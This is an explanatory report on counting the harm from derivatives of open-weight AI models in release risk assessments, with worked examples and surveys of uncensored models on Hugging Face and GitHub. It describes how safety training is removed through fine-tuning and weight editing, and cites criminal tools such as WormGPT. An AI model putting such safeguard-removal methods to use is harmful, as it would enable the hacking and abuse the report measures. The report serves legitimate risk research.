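# Counting fine-tunes, quantized copies, merges and distilled models in the risk of an open-weight release

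## What is marginal risk, and what grows out of an open release?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose internal parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. A derivative is any model that someone builds from a released model's weights or trains on its outputs. Some derivatives work better in a minority language or fit on a home computer; others answer harmful requests that the original refuses. Governments, companies and researchers commonly judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what would have happened without it. The texts that established this approach discuss derivatives but give no rule for counting them toward marginal risk.

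### Weights, safeguards and release

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long calculation. The weights are the numbers that determine how that calculation goes. During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the outputs fit the text better. Large models have tens or hundreds of billions of weights.

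After this stage, a model has no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore add safety training, which changes the model's weights to teach it to refuse. Many developers also use filters, which are separate programs that check what users type and what the model returns.

In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for abuse, block accounts and repair faults. In an open release, the developer lets others download the weights. Some releases fall in between, such as those that give the weights only to vetted researchers. Most open-weight models are not "open source" in the strict sense, because their developers hold back the training data and code. For misuse, though, the weights matter most, because an outsider who has them can change the model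 and run it on a private machine, out of the developer's sight.

A user running the model on a private machine can leave out the outside filters. Removing the safety training takes more effort, but not much. A footnote in *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), puts the cost of removing it from one of Meta's Llama 2 models at under $200 and reports that the model's performance was intact. Closed models have weak points too. Users find prompts that get around the refusals, and some companies let customers retrain the model through the programming interface. But the company can inspect the customer's training data and cut off the account.

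Advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed models, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Why nobody can recall published weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people download more than three million times a month from the model hub Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it could not change or remove the copies people have already downloaded.

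A hub can still delete a model, which deters many casual users but does little to stop determined ones. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, points out that even Llama 3.1, with its 405 billion weights, fits on a USB stick. Releasing a corrected version doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody who holds the old one has to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

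All of this also applies to derivatives. An altered copy that someone uploads is itself an open-weight model. It is just as hard to withdraw, and taking down the original does not remove it.

### From one model to a family

Suppose a company publishes Alder, an invented model with 30 billion weights, after giving it safety training and testing it. Four kinds of derivative may follow.

An **uncensored fine-tune** is a version of a model that someone has deliberately altered to stop it refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, and people do it for many harmless purposes, such as legal drafting and medical notes. Here the term also covers direct edits to the weights with the same aim as an uncensored fine-tune. Suppose a hobbyist makes Alder-Uncensored and uploads it to a hub. The skill needed to remove the safeguards then no longer matters much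 because, as Tse and colleagues observe, one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users, who need only download and run it.

A **quantized copy** stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. At 16 bits per weight, Alder takes up 30 billion × 2 bytes, or 60 gigabytes, which is more than an ordinary home computer's graphics card can hold. At 4 bits it takes up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card, but every weight has some rounding error. Anyone can quantize Alder-Uncensored in the same way, producing a copy that lacks the refusals and runs on cheaper hardware.

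A **merge** combines the weights of two or more models into one. In the simplest method the maker takes a weighted average, number by number:

w(merge) = λ · w(A) + (1 − λ) · w(B)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the share of model A. If a given weight is 0.20 in one parent and 0.26 in the other, an even average makes it 0.23. The numbers have to correspond for this to work, so the parents are usually fine-tunes of the same original. Merging needs no new training data. Someone might average Alder-Uncensored with a version of Alder tuned for programming, hoping for a model that programs well and seldom refuses.

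**Distillation** trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A small firm might ask Alder a few hundred thousand questions and train its own 7-billion-weight model to imitate the answers. The student contains none of Alder's weights and may have a different design. A firm can also distill a closed model if the provider doesn't notice or doesn't mind, but with an open teacher there is no provider to stop it.

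The four kinds can be combined. Someone can quantize a merge of a fine-tune, or distil from it, and after a few such steps the company that released Alder may not know the result exists. A model's lineage is the record of which models it descends from, and it is often incomplete. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models commonly go through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across national borders, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable when one of them does harm.

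### Marginal risk and its six steps

By early 2024, some researchers were warning that open models could aid bioweapons and cyberattacks, while others called these fears overblown. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that much of the disagreement came from studies that measured different things. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build applications.) One study might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another might show that the same information is on the internet. Both findings can be right, so an assessor who wants to know whether the model adds danger has to compare it with a baseline, such as what people can already find online.

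Hence marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. In symbols:

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The baseline is the models and tools that people would have without the release, which makes the formula slightly stricter than the verbal definition. If a rival company is about to publish a similar model anyway, comparing Alder with today's tools will overstate what Alder adds.

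Kapoor and colleagues adapted their procedure from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, the way someone would carry it out, and the people who might try, with their resources.
2. Establish the existing risk, without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
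4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk, given that risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the new risk, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show by itself that open models make things worse.

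They also worked through two cases of their own. For the automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That judgment reflected the technology of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that in April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began, and it treats the lag of open models as time for defenders to prepare. The six-step method is less dated than the judgment because it takes the state of the technology as an input.

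Kapoor and colleagues' other case was sexual imagery of real people made without consent, where they found considerable marginal risk, largely because of derivatives. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but open image models let someone fine-tune a model to depict a specific person and then publish it, after which non-experts could use it with little effort. Kapoor and colleagues argue that stopping the spread of the general models is not feasible, since many of them run on a phone or laptop, but that a crackdown on versions tailored for this abuse is both feasible and warranted.

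The paper lists quantization and fine-tuning among the ways users adapt open models, acknowledges that users can fine-tune safety measures away, and mentions merging as a possible benefit to open developers. But none of its six steps requires the assessor to work out which derivatives a release will produce or how far they will spread. In the imagery case, derivatives appear as evidence at step four because the harm had already happened and journalists had reported it. An assessor looking at Alder the week before its release has no such reports.

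### The NTIA's three conditions

The US government took up the idea within months. An executive order of October 2023 had called for a report to the president on powerful models with widely available weights, and the NTIA, an agency of the Department of Commerce, collected 332 public comments before publishing it. Commenters generally supported a marginal analysis, Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla among them. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) accordingly counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

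- It is greater for models with open weights than for comparable closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the order's definition.
- It comes from future open releases, over and above the models whose weights are already out.

The last condition is there because restrictions can do the most about models that nobody has released yet. It also means that every open release raises the baseline against which the agency would measure later ones. The NTIA warned, however, that the presence of one unsafe model is no good reason to distribute another. It also thought the conditions would be hard to apply, because most research concerns models already released, and evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive too late to restrict anything. The agency concluded that the evidence at the time did not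 justify limits on open weights but did not rule out future limits, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks.

The NTIA is more explicit about derivatives than Kapoor and colleagues in some places. Its glossary includes the weights of fine-tuned models under "model weights". It lists fine-tuning, quantization and merging as things people do with a released model, and in its discussion of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons it warns that "augmented, offshoot models" can spread and do harm without the developer's knowledge. But the three conditions compare classes of models and don't cover how to add up the offshoots of any one release. The definition of a dual-use foundation model also leaves out models with fewer than roughly 10 billion parameters. It would exclude Alder's 7-billion-parameter student, however much that model had learned from its teacher. The agency conceded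 that many highly capable open models were already below the threshold.

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* found that a "high-level consensus" had emerged since May 2024 that assessors should judge openness by its marginal risk. But the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), presents marginal risk as only one approach among others and calls it complex in practice, partly because it is hard to estimate what happens downstream after a model is released.

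Part of that difficulty is deciding what to compare with the baseline. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer preparing an open release has to consider a distribution of possible variants, because there will be no single deployed system to assess. The usual calculation compares one model, Alder as its makers tested it, with a baseline. But Alder's release also leads to Alder-Uncensored and a quantized copy of it that runs on a gaming computer, as well as a merge with two parents and a distilled student that shares none of Alder's weights. How much of the harm these models do should count toward the risk of releasing Alder?

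## What would it mean to count derivatives in a release's marginal risk?

The definition of marginal risk answers part of the question. It compares harm with the release to harm without it, and both include harm that people do with any model. Suppose someone uses Alder-Uncensored to break into a hospital's network, and nobody would have broken in had Alder stayed private. The break-in counts as harm with the release, even if Alder's developer has never heard of Alder-Uncensored.

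Derivatives belong in the second term too. A world without Alder still contains older open models, along with the uncensored fine-tunes, quantized copies and merges that people have made from them. Some of the people who would use Alder's derivatives would turn to these instead. Splitting each term by the kind of model involved gives:

marginal risk = (O₁ + D₁) − (O₀ + D₀) = (O₁ − O₀) + (D₁ − D₀)

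O is the expected harm people do with models as published, and D is the expected harm they do with derivatives. The subscript 1 marks the world with Alder's release, and 0 marks the world without it. Harm that is the same in both worlds cancels out, so an assessor can drop it from both.

These quantities only make sense over a stated period. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as expected harm over a specified time and adds that risk is not a fixed property of a model in isolation. Alder has no derivatives on the day of its release, but a year later they may account for more harm than Alder itself.

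The assessor also has to define "no release". GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. Kapoor and colleagues also allow hypothetical baselines, such as offering the same model through a programming interface. The choice affects which derivatives count in the no-release case. A human baseline has none, while a programming interface may let customers make fine-tunes that stay on the company's servers. For a decision about publishing Alder, the relevant baseline is whatever its developer would do otherwise.

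### Three places to stop

Following every consequence of a release is a great deal of work, and assessors stop at different points.

A release-only count covers only the model as published. The assessor tests Alder and older models with their safety training in place and compares the results. The comparison excludes derivatives of both Alder and the older models.

In a worst-case count, the developer builds the most dangerous version of the model it can and tests it before release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes such a test of the company's open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its staff fine-tuned variants to comply with harmful requests and ran them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The variants gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded from this and its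 other tests that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Tse and colleagues recommend the same approach, in which an assessor tracks the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. This count is complete before any outsider has altered, shared or used the model.

Even a worst-case estimate of marginal risk can count derivatives of the new model but not those of the existing models it is compared with. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), studied how much malicious capability gpt-oss would add to existing technology. They fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks but tested DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking without such fine-tuning. They partly compensated by also testing Perplexity Deep Research, which appears to build on DeepSeek R1, to see what further development might add. Comparing an altered model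 with unaltered ones tends to overstate what the new model adds, which is the safer error before an irreversible release.

An ecosystem count covers all the derivatives an assessor expects, how far they spread and what people do with them, both with the release and without it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do part of this for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They add up the harm that AI contributes, then multiply the total by 1 if the developer releases the model through a public API, or by 2 if it releases the weights, because open weights permit copying, fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they put the added harm at $67.9 billion a year through a public API and $135.8 billion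 with open weights.

That factor of 2 therefore includes the effect of derivatives without isolating it. Anterola and colleagues use the same factor for amateur phishing and for attacks by nation states, and they describe it as their own uncited prior. They warn against using their figures in release decisions without independent validation. Their baseline is also a problem because it is cybercrime without AI, so the $135.8 billion includes harm that people would have done anyway with derivatives of older open models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a "pre-AI" baseline and finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind they use.

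### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose analysts forecast successful break-ins at hospitals over the year after Alder's release. With the release, they expect people to cause 1 break-in using Alder as published and 6 using its derivatives. Without it, they expect people to use older models instead, causing 0.8 break-ins with those models as published and 5 with their derivatives.

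| Incidents a year (invented) | With the release | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models as published | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Derivatives | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 5.8 | 1.2 |

The release-only count gives 0.2 incidents a year, or one extra break-in every five years, and the ecosystem count gives 1.2. The gross footprint, which includes all the harm people do with Alder and its derivatives and subtracts nothing, is 7 incidents a year.

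The release-only figure is useful to a developer working on the model itself. It shows whether Alder's refusals hold up better than those of older models, and the developer can measure it before release. But it omits five-sixths of the risk the release adds, and it gives developers an incentive to improve the published model's refusals while ignoring derivatives. If better safety training cut the incidents with Alder as published from 1 to 0.5, the release-only count would fall to −0.3, and the release would appear to make hospitals safer. The ecosystem count would still be 0.7, or more if some of the people whom Alder refused downloaded Alder-Uncensored.

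The gross footprint matters to those who deal with the harm. Hospitals and police face all 7 incidents, whether or not they would have happened without Alder, and a model hub may want to know how much abuse involves a family of models. But the figure misleads anyone deciding whether to publish, because keeping Alder private would prevent 1.2 incidents, not 7.

GovAI draws a similar distinction between absolute and marginal risk and considers marginal risk generally easier to measure. That is plausible when comparing two models in a laboratory. Once derivatives are in circulation, however, marginal risk may be harder to measure than absolute risk. Investigators can try to count the incidents that occur, but to measure marginal risk they would also have to estimate how many would have occurred without the release, which nobody can observe.

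The ecosystem count fits the release decision best, but it is a fairly small difference between two larger estimates. If each total could be wrong by 1 in either direction, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.8 to 3.2. The range is probably narrower, because an assessor who overestimates how many people attack hospitals will do so in both totals.

The ecosystem count can also be lower than the release-only count. Suppose that without Alder, people would have used worse derivatives of older models and caused 6.5 incidents with them instead of 5. The ecosystem count would then be 7 − 7.3 = −0.3, while the release-only count would still be 0.2.

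The table leaves out the worst-case count because its result is a test score. For example, the most dangerous version of Alder might complete 42 of 100 hacking tasks, and a similarly altered older model might complete 40. These scores don't measure how many people will use either model. If a quantized copy put the altered Alder within reach of twice as many attackers, its score would not rise. The test is most informative when the score is very low, because if even the worst version is no help in an attack, its spread will add few incidents of that kind.

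Percentages can also mislead. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), recommend stating added risk in absolute terms. If heart attacks and sharks each killed 5% more people than before, nearly all the extra deaths would be from heart attacks. In the example, the ecosystem count adds more harm than the release-only count, but it is a smaller percentage increase on its own baseline, about 21% compared with 25%.

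### When every release adds only a little

In a LessWrong discussion of a post titled *marginal risk is bs*, one critic objects that marginal risk has become an institution that justifies unacceptable risk-taking. An example adapted from that discussion has three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without one of the three, it is still 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points, although together they make a catastrophe almost certain.

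Interchangeable open models raise the same problem. If three companies publish models that are equally good bases for uncensored fine-tunes, withholding any one of them changes little, so each company's ecosystem count may be close to zero. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

This is a good reason to publish the gross footprint alongside the net figure, because the footprint measures the harm people do with models that each add little. It is a weaker reason to stop subtracting. A regulator who can act on all three companies should apply the same formula to the three releases together, comparing the world with all of them to the world with none.

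### The argument for counting

The case for including derivatives rests on four premises:

1. The marginal risk of a release is the difference in expected harm between the world with it and the world without it.
2. Publishing a model's weights leads to derivatives that would not otherwise exist.
3. People do harm with those derivatives that they would not do with the model as published.
4. The harm that people would otherwise have done with derivatives of older models does not exactly cancel this out.

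If all four hold, an assessment that leaves derivatives out gets the marginal risk wrong.

The first premise is the standard definition of marginal risk. The critic on LessWrong rejects marginal risk altogether, but a measure of gross harm would include derivatives even more clearly. The second premise is hard to dispute for fine-tunes, quantized copies and merges, since nobody outside the company can alter weights without having them. It is weaker for distillation, which also works on closed models.

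The way safeguards fail is evidence for the third. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that developers test the safety of one version of a model. A model that passes may have descendants that would fail, no mechanism ensures that anyone tests them before use, and the gap widens with each generation. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, so this can happen without bad intentions. Their framework allows full open release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and its likely modifications, including uncensored ones.

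Few developers test with this in mind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

The fourth premise is the most open to challenge. People who want an uncensored model might make one from an older release and do nearly as much harm with it. How often they would is an empirical question. If derivatives caused the same total harm with or without the new release, they would add nothing to its marginal risk, but an assessor could discover that only by estimating the harm in both cases. The argument therefore shows that derivatives belong in the calculation, but not that they add much to the marginal risk.

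### Someone else's free act

A hobbyist, not Alder's developer, made Alder-Uncensored, and someone else broke into the hospital. On a common view of responsibility, a later person's deliberate wrongdoing relieves earlier contributors of some or all of the blame. It may therefore seem unfair to attribute the break-in to Alder's release.

This may be right as a view about blame, but it would exclude far too much as a rule for estimating risk. Someone who misuses Alder as published also acts freely. An assessor who left out every harm that depends on another person's choice would have to put the risk of intentional misuse at zero for every model, open or closed.

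Risk analysts routinely treat such choices as quantities to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of misuse from the number of people who attempt an attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each step succeeds and the damage from a success. The 6 incidents in the example could come from 300 people who use Alder's derivatives to make 2 attempts each, with a 1% chance of success per attempt (300 × 2 × 0.01 = 6). An assessor can estimate all of these numbers without deciding who is at fault. Safety standards also support this practice, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws on them to argue that an assessment should cover a system's foreseeable misuses as well as its intended uses.

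Marginal risk is a poor measure of blame in any case. Suppose Alder, the hobbyist and the attacker were each necessary for a break-in at a hospital. Each then contributed one incident, so their contributions add up to three, although only one incident occurred. (Merges with several parents raise a similar problem.) So a developer is not liable just because the ecosystem count is high, and the count stays the same even if the developer is innocent.

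### Forecasts too uncertain to use

A more practical objection is that nobody can predict what thousands of strangers will do with a model. An assessor working before release has less information than one working afterwards. Casper and colleagues report that even after release, the spread, use and effects of open-weight models are hard to track, which makes it harder to study the risks or compare them with the benefits.

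Leaving derivatives out is also a forecast, because it sets D₁ − D₀ at zero and so assumes that Alder's derivatives will add exactly as much harm as they displace. An assessor who believes that should say so and give reasons. One who thinks the net effect of derivatives is between −0.5 and 3 incidents should add that to the release-only figure of 0.2 and report a range from −0.3 to 3.2. That range may be too wide to decide the matter, but reporting 0.2 alone would hide the uncertainty.

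One method for making such estimates comes from Murray and colleagues, who ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and revise them, and a computer simulation then combines the ranges. To check the process, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, who disputed all three. This suggests that informed people can tell a reasonable figure from a bad one, though a single reviewer is weak evidence. One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates rare, extreme losses.

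Forecasters can also use the record of earlier releases. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, traced them into applications on GitHub, and found that a few model families have a disproportionate influence downstream. An assessor could therefore begin with what people made from Alder's predecessor. That record doesn't measure how much harm people did, and estimating harm from the number of models requires further assumptions.

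A serious remaining worry is that, with evidence this thin, an assessor can choose a number to suit a conclusion already reached. The multiplier of 2 for open weights is a guess, and the result can depend heavily on it. Anterola and colleagues at least disclose where their number came from, so a critic can replace it and recalculate.

### Counting the useful derivatives

Anyone who counts a release's harmful derivatives must also count the useful ones, as defenders of open models rightly insist. The formula already includes derivatives that prevent harm. Thinking Machines gives two examples. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models into gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of safety classifiers that check content against a written policy. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

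Suppose hospitals use a similar derivative of Alder to repair their systems, preventing 0.5 break-ins a year. The expected harm with the release falls from 7 to 6.5, and the ecosystem count falls from 1.2 to 0.7. But defenders could also have built something from an older model. If that would have prevented 0.4 break-ins a year, the harm without the release falls from 5.8 to 5.4, and the ecosystem count is 1.1. The count therefore includes only the harm that derivatives cause or prevent beyond what would have happened without the release.

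Some of the defensive benefit is available without an open release. OpenAI holds the weights of gpt-oss and could have fine-tuned them without publishing them. Thinking Machines cites the two projects in support of giving vetted defenders access to fine-tuning, which a company can offer on its own servers before it releases any weights. Publication extends the benefit to people whom no company has vetted. Research also often depends on the weights themselves. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that, among the studies it assessed, most of those that fine-tuned models or examined their internals needed the weights, because closed providers usually offer only limited fine-tuning and limited access to internals.

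Many derivatives are useful without preventing any harm. A fine-tune of Alder that writes good Welsh or drafts medical notes doesn't change the number of break-ins. Such benefits should be calculated separately, as the expected benefit with the release minus the expected benefit without it. NTIA took this view in 2024 when it applied its three conditions to marginal benefits as well as marginal risks. It would be inconsistent for an assessor to count the benefits to every clinic that uses a fine-tune of Alder but count only the harm done with the model as published.

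The two results may not be measured in the same unit, and no formula determines how many better medical notes would justify an extra break-in at a hospital. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks and leaves out what society loses when a developer withholds a model.

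## How many uncensored fine-tunes are there, and what are they used for?

To estimate the harm from Alder's derivatives, an assessor would want to know how many uncensored fine-tunes will appear, how many people will use them and what for. Researchers have counted uncensored models fairly well, but they know much less about the users, and the evidence of harm from text models is mostly anecdotal. The best-documented harm comes from fine-tunes of open image models, which people use to make sexual images of real women and children.

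### Counting the models

Three large surveys cover Hugging Face, the main hub for text models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company ran 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories, which are pages on the hub that hold a model's files and description. GPT-5, a closed OpenAI model, rejected 30% of them as irrelevant and sorted the rest into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. A model counted as original if someone had deliberately weakened its refusals, rather than just repackaged a model that already lacked them.

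At least 1,055 accounts published the originals, and 61% of these accounts published only one, while 22 accounts produced 31% of the originals. With so many independent producers, an uncensored version of Alder would not depend on any particular one taking an interest.

The main weakness is that nobody compared GPT-5's decisions with human ones, so the error rate is unknown. If one in ten of the originals was misclassified, the true figure would be about 3,100. The count could also be too low, because search terms miss models whose makers don't advertise the missing safeguards. 10a Labs also classified the repositories without running the models in them.

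Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, did test how some of the models behave. A keyword search up to September 2025 found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. A script picked 20 modified models, favouring large and recent ones, and Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to these and to five unmodified models. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average and the modified ones with 80.0%. (10a Labs cites 74.1% for the modified models, a figure from an earlier preprint.) For plainly harmful instructions, such as a request for a phishing script, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. GPT-5 graded the answers here too, but Sokhansanj checked 300 of them by hand and agreed with GPT-5 about compliance in 99.7% of cases.

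This is good evidence that the modifications work, but the 80% figure does not measure how dangerous the models are. Partial answers counted as compliance, and the grading did not cover whether an answer was correct or useful to a criminal. Some of the requests were for political speech that Chinese rules restrict, such as a poem in praise of Tibetan independence. The comparison is also looser than a before-and-after test, because the five unmodified models did not include the parents of most of the 20 modified ones. The smallest model tested had 14 billion weights, while the most common size in the collection was about 8 billion.

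The count of 8,608 may include models that aren't uncensored. One of the search terms was "roleplay", which also matches models that people tuned for games and fiction without necessarily changing what the models refuse. Sokhansanj warns that a model in the collection may still refuse some requests.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used lineage to find uncensored models that a keyword search would miss. A model's page may not mention safeguards but may list its parent model and training data. If the parent is uncensored and the data contains no refusals, the new model is probably uncensored too. The team built a graph linking 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, labelled some of them by hand, and trained a neural network to infer the rest. The network identified 11,598 models as uncensored.

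The network classified 99% of the labelled models correctly, compared with 74% for keyword matching. That test was easier than the real task because the labelled examples were mostly clear cases, either models advertised as uncensored or models from established organisations that described their safety training. The team also put 55 harmful prompts to a sample of 84 models that the network had marked as uncensored and 22 that it had marked as censored. The models marked as uncensored answered 69% of the prompts without a refusal, and those marked as censored answered 23%.

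Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, whether someone removed them or they were never there. Their count of 11,598 therefore includes ordinary releases such as Mistral 7B and GPT-Neo, which are not fine-tunes or any other kind of derivative, so it is not a count of models whose safeguards people removed.

| Survey | Data up to | All models counted | Originals only | Downloads |
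|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | 3,471 | not reported |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | not separated | 43 million |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | about 2,170 | about 179 million |

The totals are closer than the methods would suggest, and most of the models counted are repackaged versions of others. Compressed copies make up 67% of the models in the 10a Labs survey and 75% of those in Lin and colleagues' survey. Excluding copies and merges, the number of distinct uncensored text models was probably in the low thousands by early 2026, and it has grown since. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, from May 2026, reports over 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, meaning models whose weights have been edited directly to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. That figure probably includes copies.

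The 8,608 repositories were about 0.4% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face when Sokhansanj collected the data.

### Downloads and users

A model on a hub does no harm until someone runs it, and the surveys measure use mainly through downloads. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in all. But ten models account for 85 million of these. Seven of the ten, with 73 million downloads between them, are versions of Mistral 7B, GPT-Neo and an older model called GPT-J, and many of the people who downloaded them presumably just wanted a small open model. About 92% of the models on the list had at most 10,000 downloads each.

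Sokhansanj's figure of 43 million downloads is a better guide to the demand for altered models. That total for the whole collection is close to the 38 million downloads that one popular unaltered model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had at the time.

Neither figure measures the number of users. Someone who rents a new cloud machine for every session may download the same model dozens of times. Hugging Face also doesn't count copies that people pass to friends or get from other sites. About 10% of the repositories in Sokhansanj's collection had no download figures. The number of users could be far below 43 million, and nobody has a reliable way to work it out.

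The number of uncensored models is also a poor guide to how many people use them. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for applications that run on uncensored models. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 each month by late 2025. The growth began before there were many more uncensored models, and it coincided with improvements in Ollama, a program that lets people run models on their own computers with a single command. Dolphin, one family of uncensored models, powers 30% of the applications, largely because it is in Ollama's standard catalogue.

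For Alder, then, the risk depends less on how many uncensored versions exist than on whether one becomes easy to install through such a catalogue, because versions that nobody runs add little to it.

### What people build

The applications are the best available evidence of what people do with uncensored text models. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub. General chatbots make up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools make up 16% each. The rest include programming tools and applications for erotic role-play and storytelling. The company classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous.

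Lin and colleagues got a very different result from a similar search. Two security professionals reviewed the candidates by hand and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged most of them benign and only 14, or 6%, malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling that the team classed as "not safe for work", and none was for hacking. Such content is often erotic, but one of the 14, HitlerGPT, imitates Hitler and produces racist hate.

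Part of the gap may be real, since the 10a Labs data runs eight months later and covers a period of fast growth. But the two teams also classified applications differently. Lin and colleagues count erotic role-play as malicious, although much of it is fiction for adults and is legal. 10a Labs sorted applications into "malicious" and "ambiguous", so a program that summarises documents with an uncensored model would count as ambiguous even if nobody could do much harm with it. The 25% is the malicious share of code repositories, not of the use of uncensored models, and a repository with no users counts as much as one with thousands.

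Most of these projects seem to be small. GitHub users can mark a project with a star, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. One tool for offensive hacking had 201 stars. There were nine dedicated malware generators.

Commercial services reach more people. Lin and colleagues started with 853 web services that advertised uncensored AI, and used settings pages, user discussions and network traffic to identify the models behind them. They confirmed that 52 used uncensored open models. Of these, 37 offered "not safe for work" role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One of the role-play services, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users on its discussion server, at least 183 of whom mentioned paying for a subscription. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, commissioned a new uncensored model from the creator of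 Dolphin, and 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that used either that model or Venice.ai's API.

In the survey by Lin and colleagues, model makers labeled about 30% of the models for "not safe for work" role-play and under 4% for offensive cybersecurity. These labels also suggest that sexual content and unrestricted conversation are the main attractions, and that hacking is a minority interest. Hacking could still cause most of the harm if a few capable criminals are among those interested in it.

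### Evidence of crime

There is evidence that criminals use uncensored text models, but it does not show what they achieve with them. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that concerned uncensored models. Twenty of these advertised applications, including WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that its sellers claim runs on GPT-J. In the others, experienced users recommended models to people who wanted a free alternative to such products. The listings show that there is a market, but sellers have reasons to exaggerate, and no listing identifies a victim.

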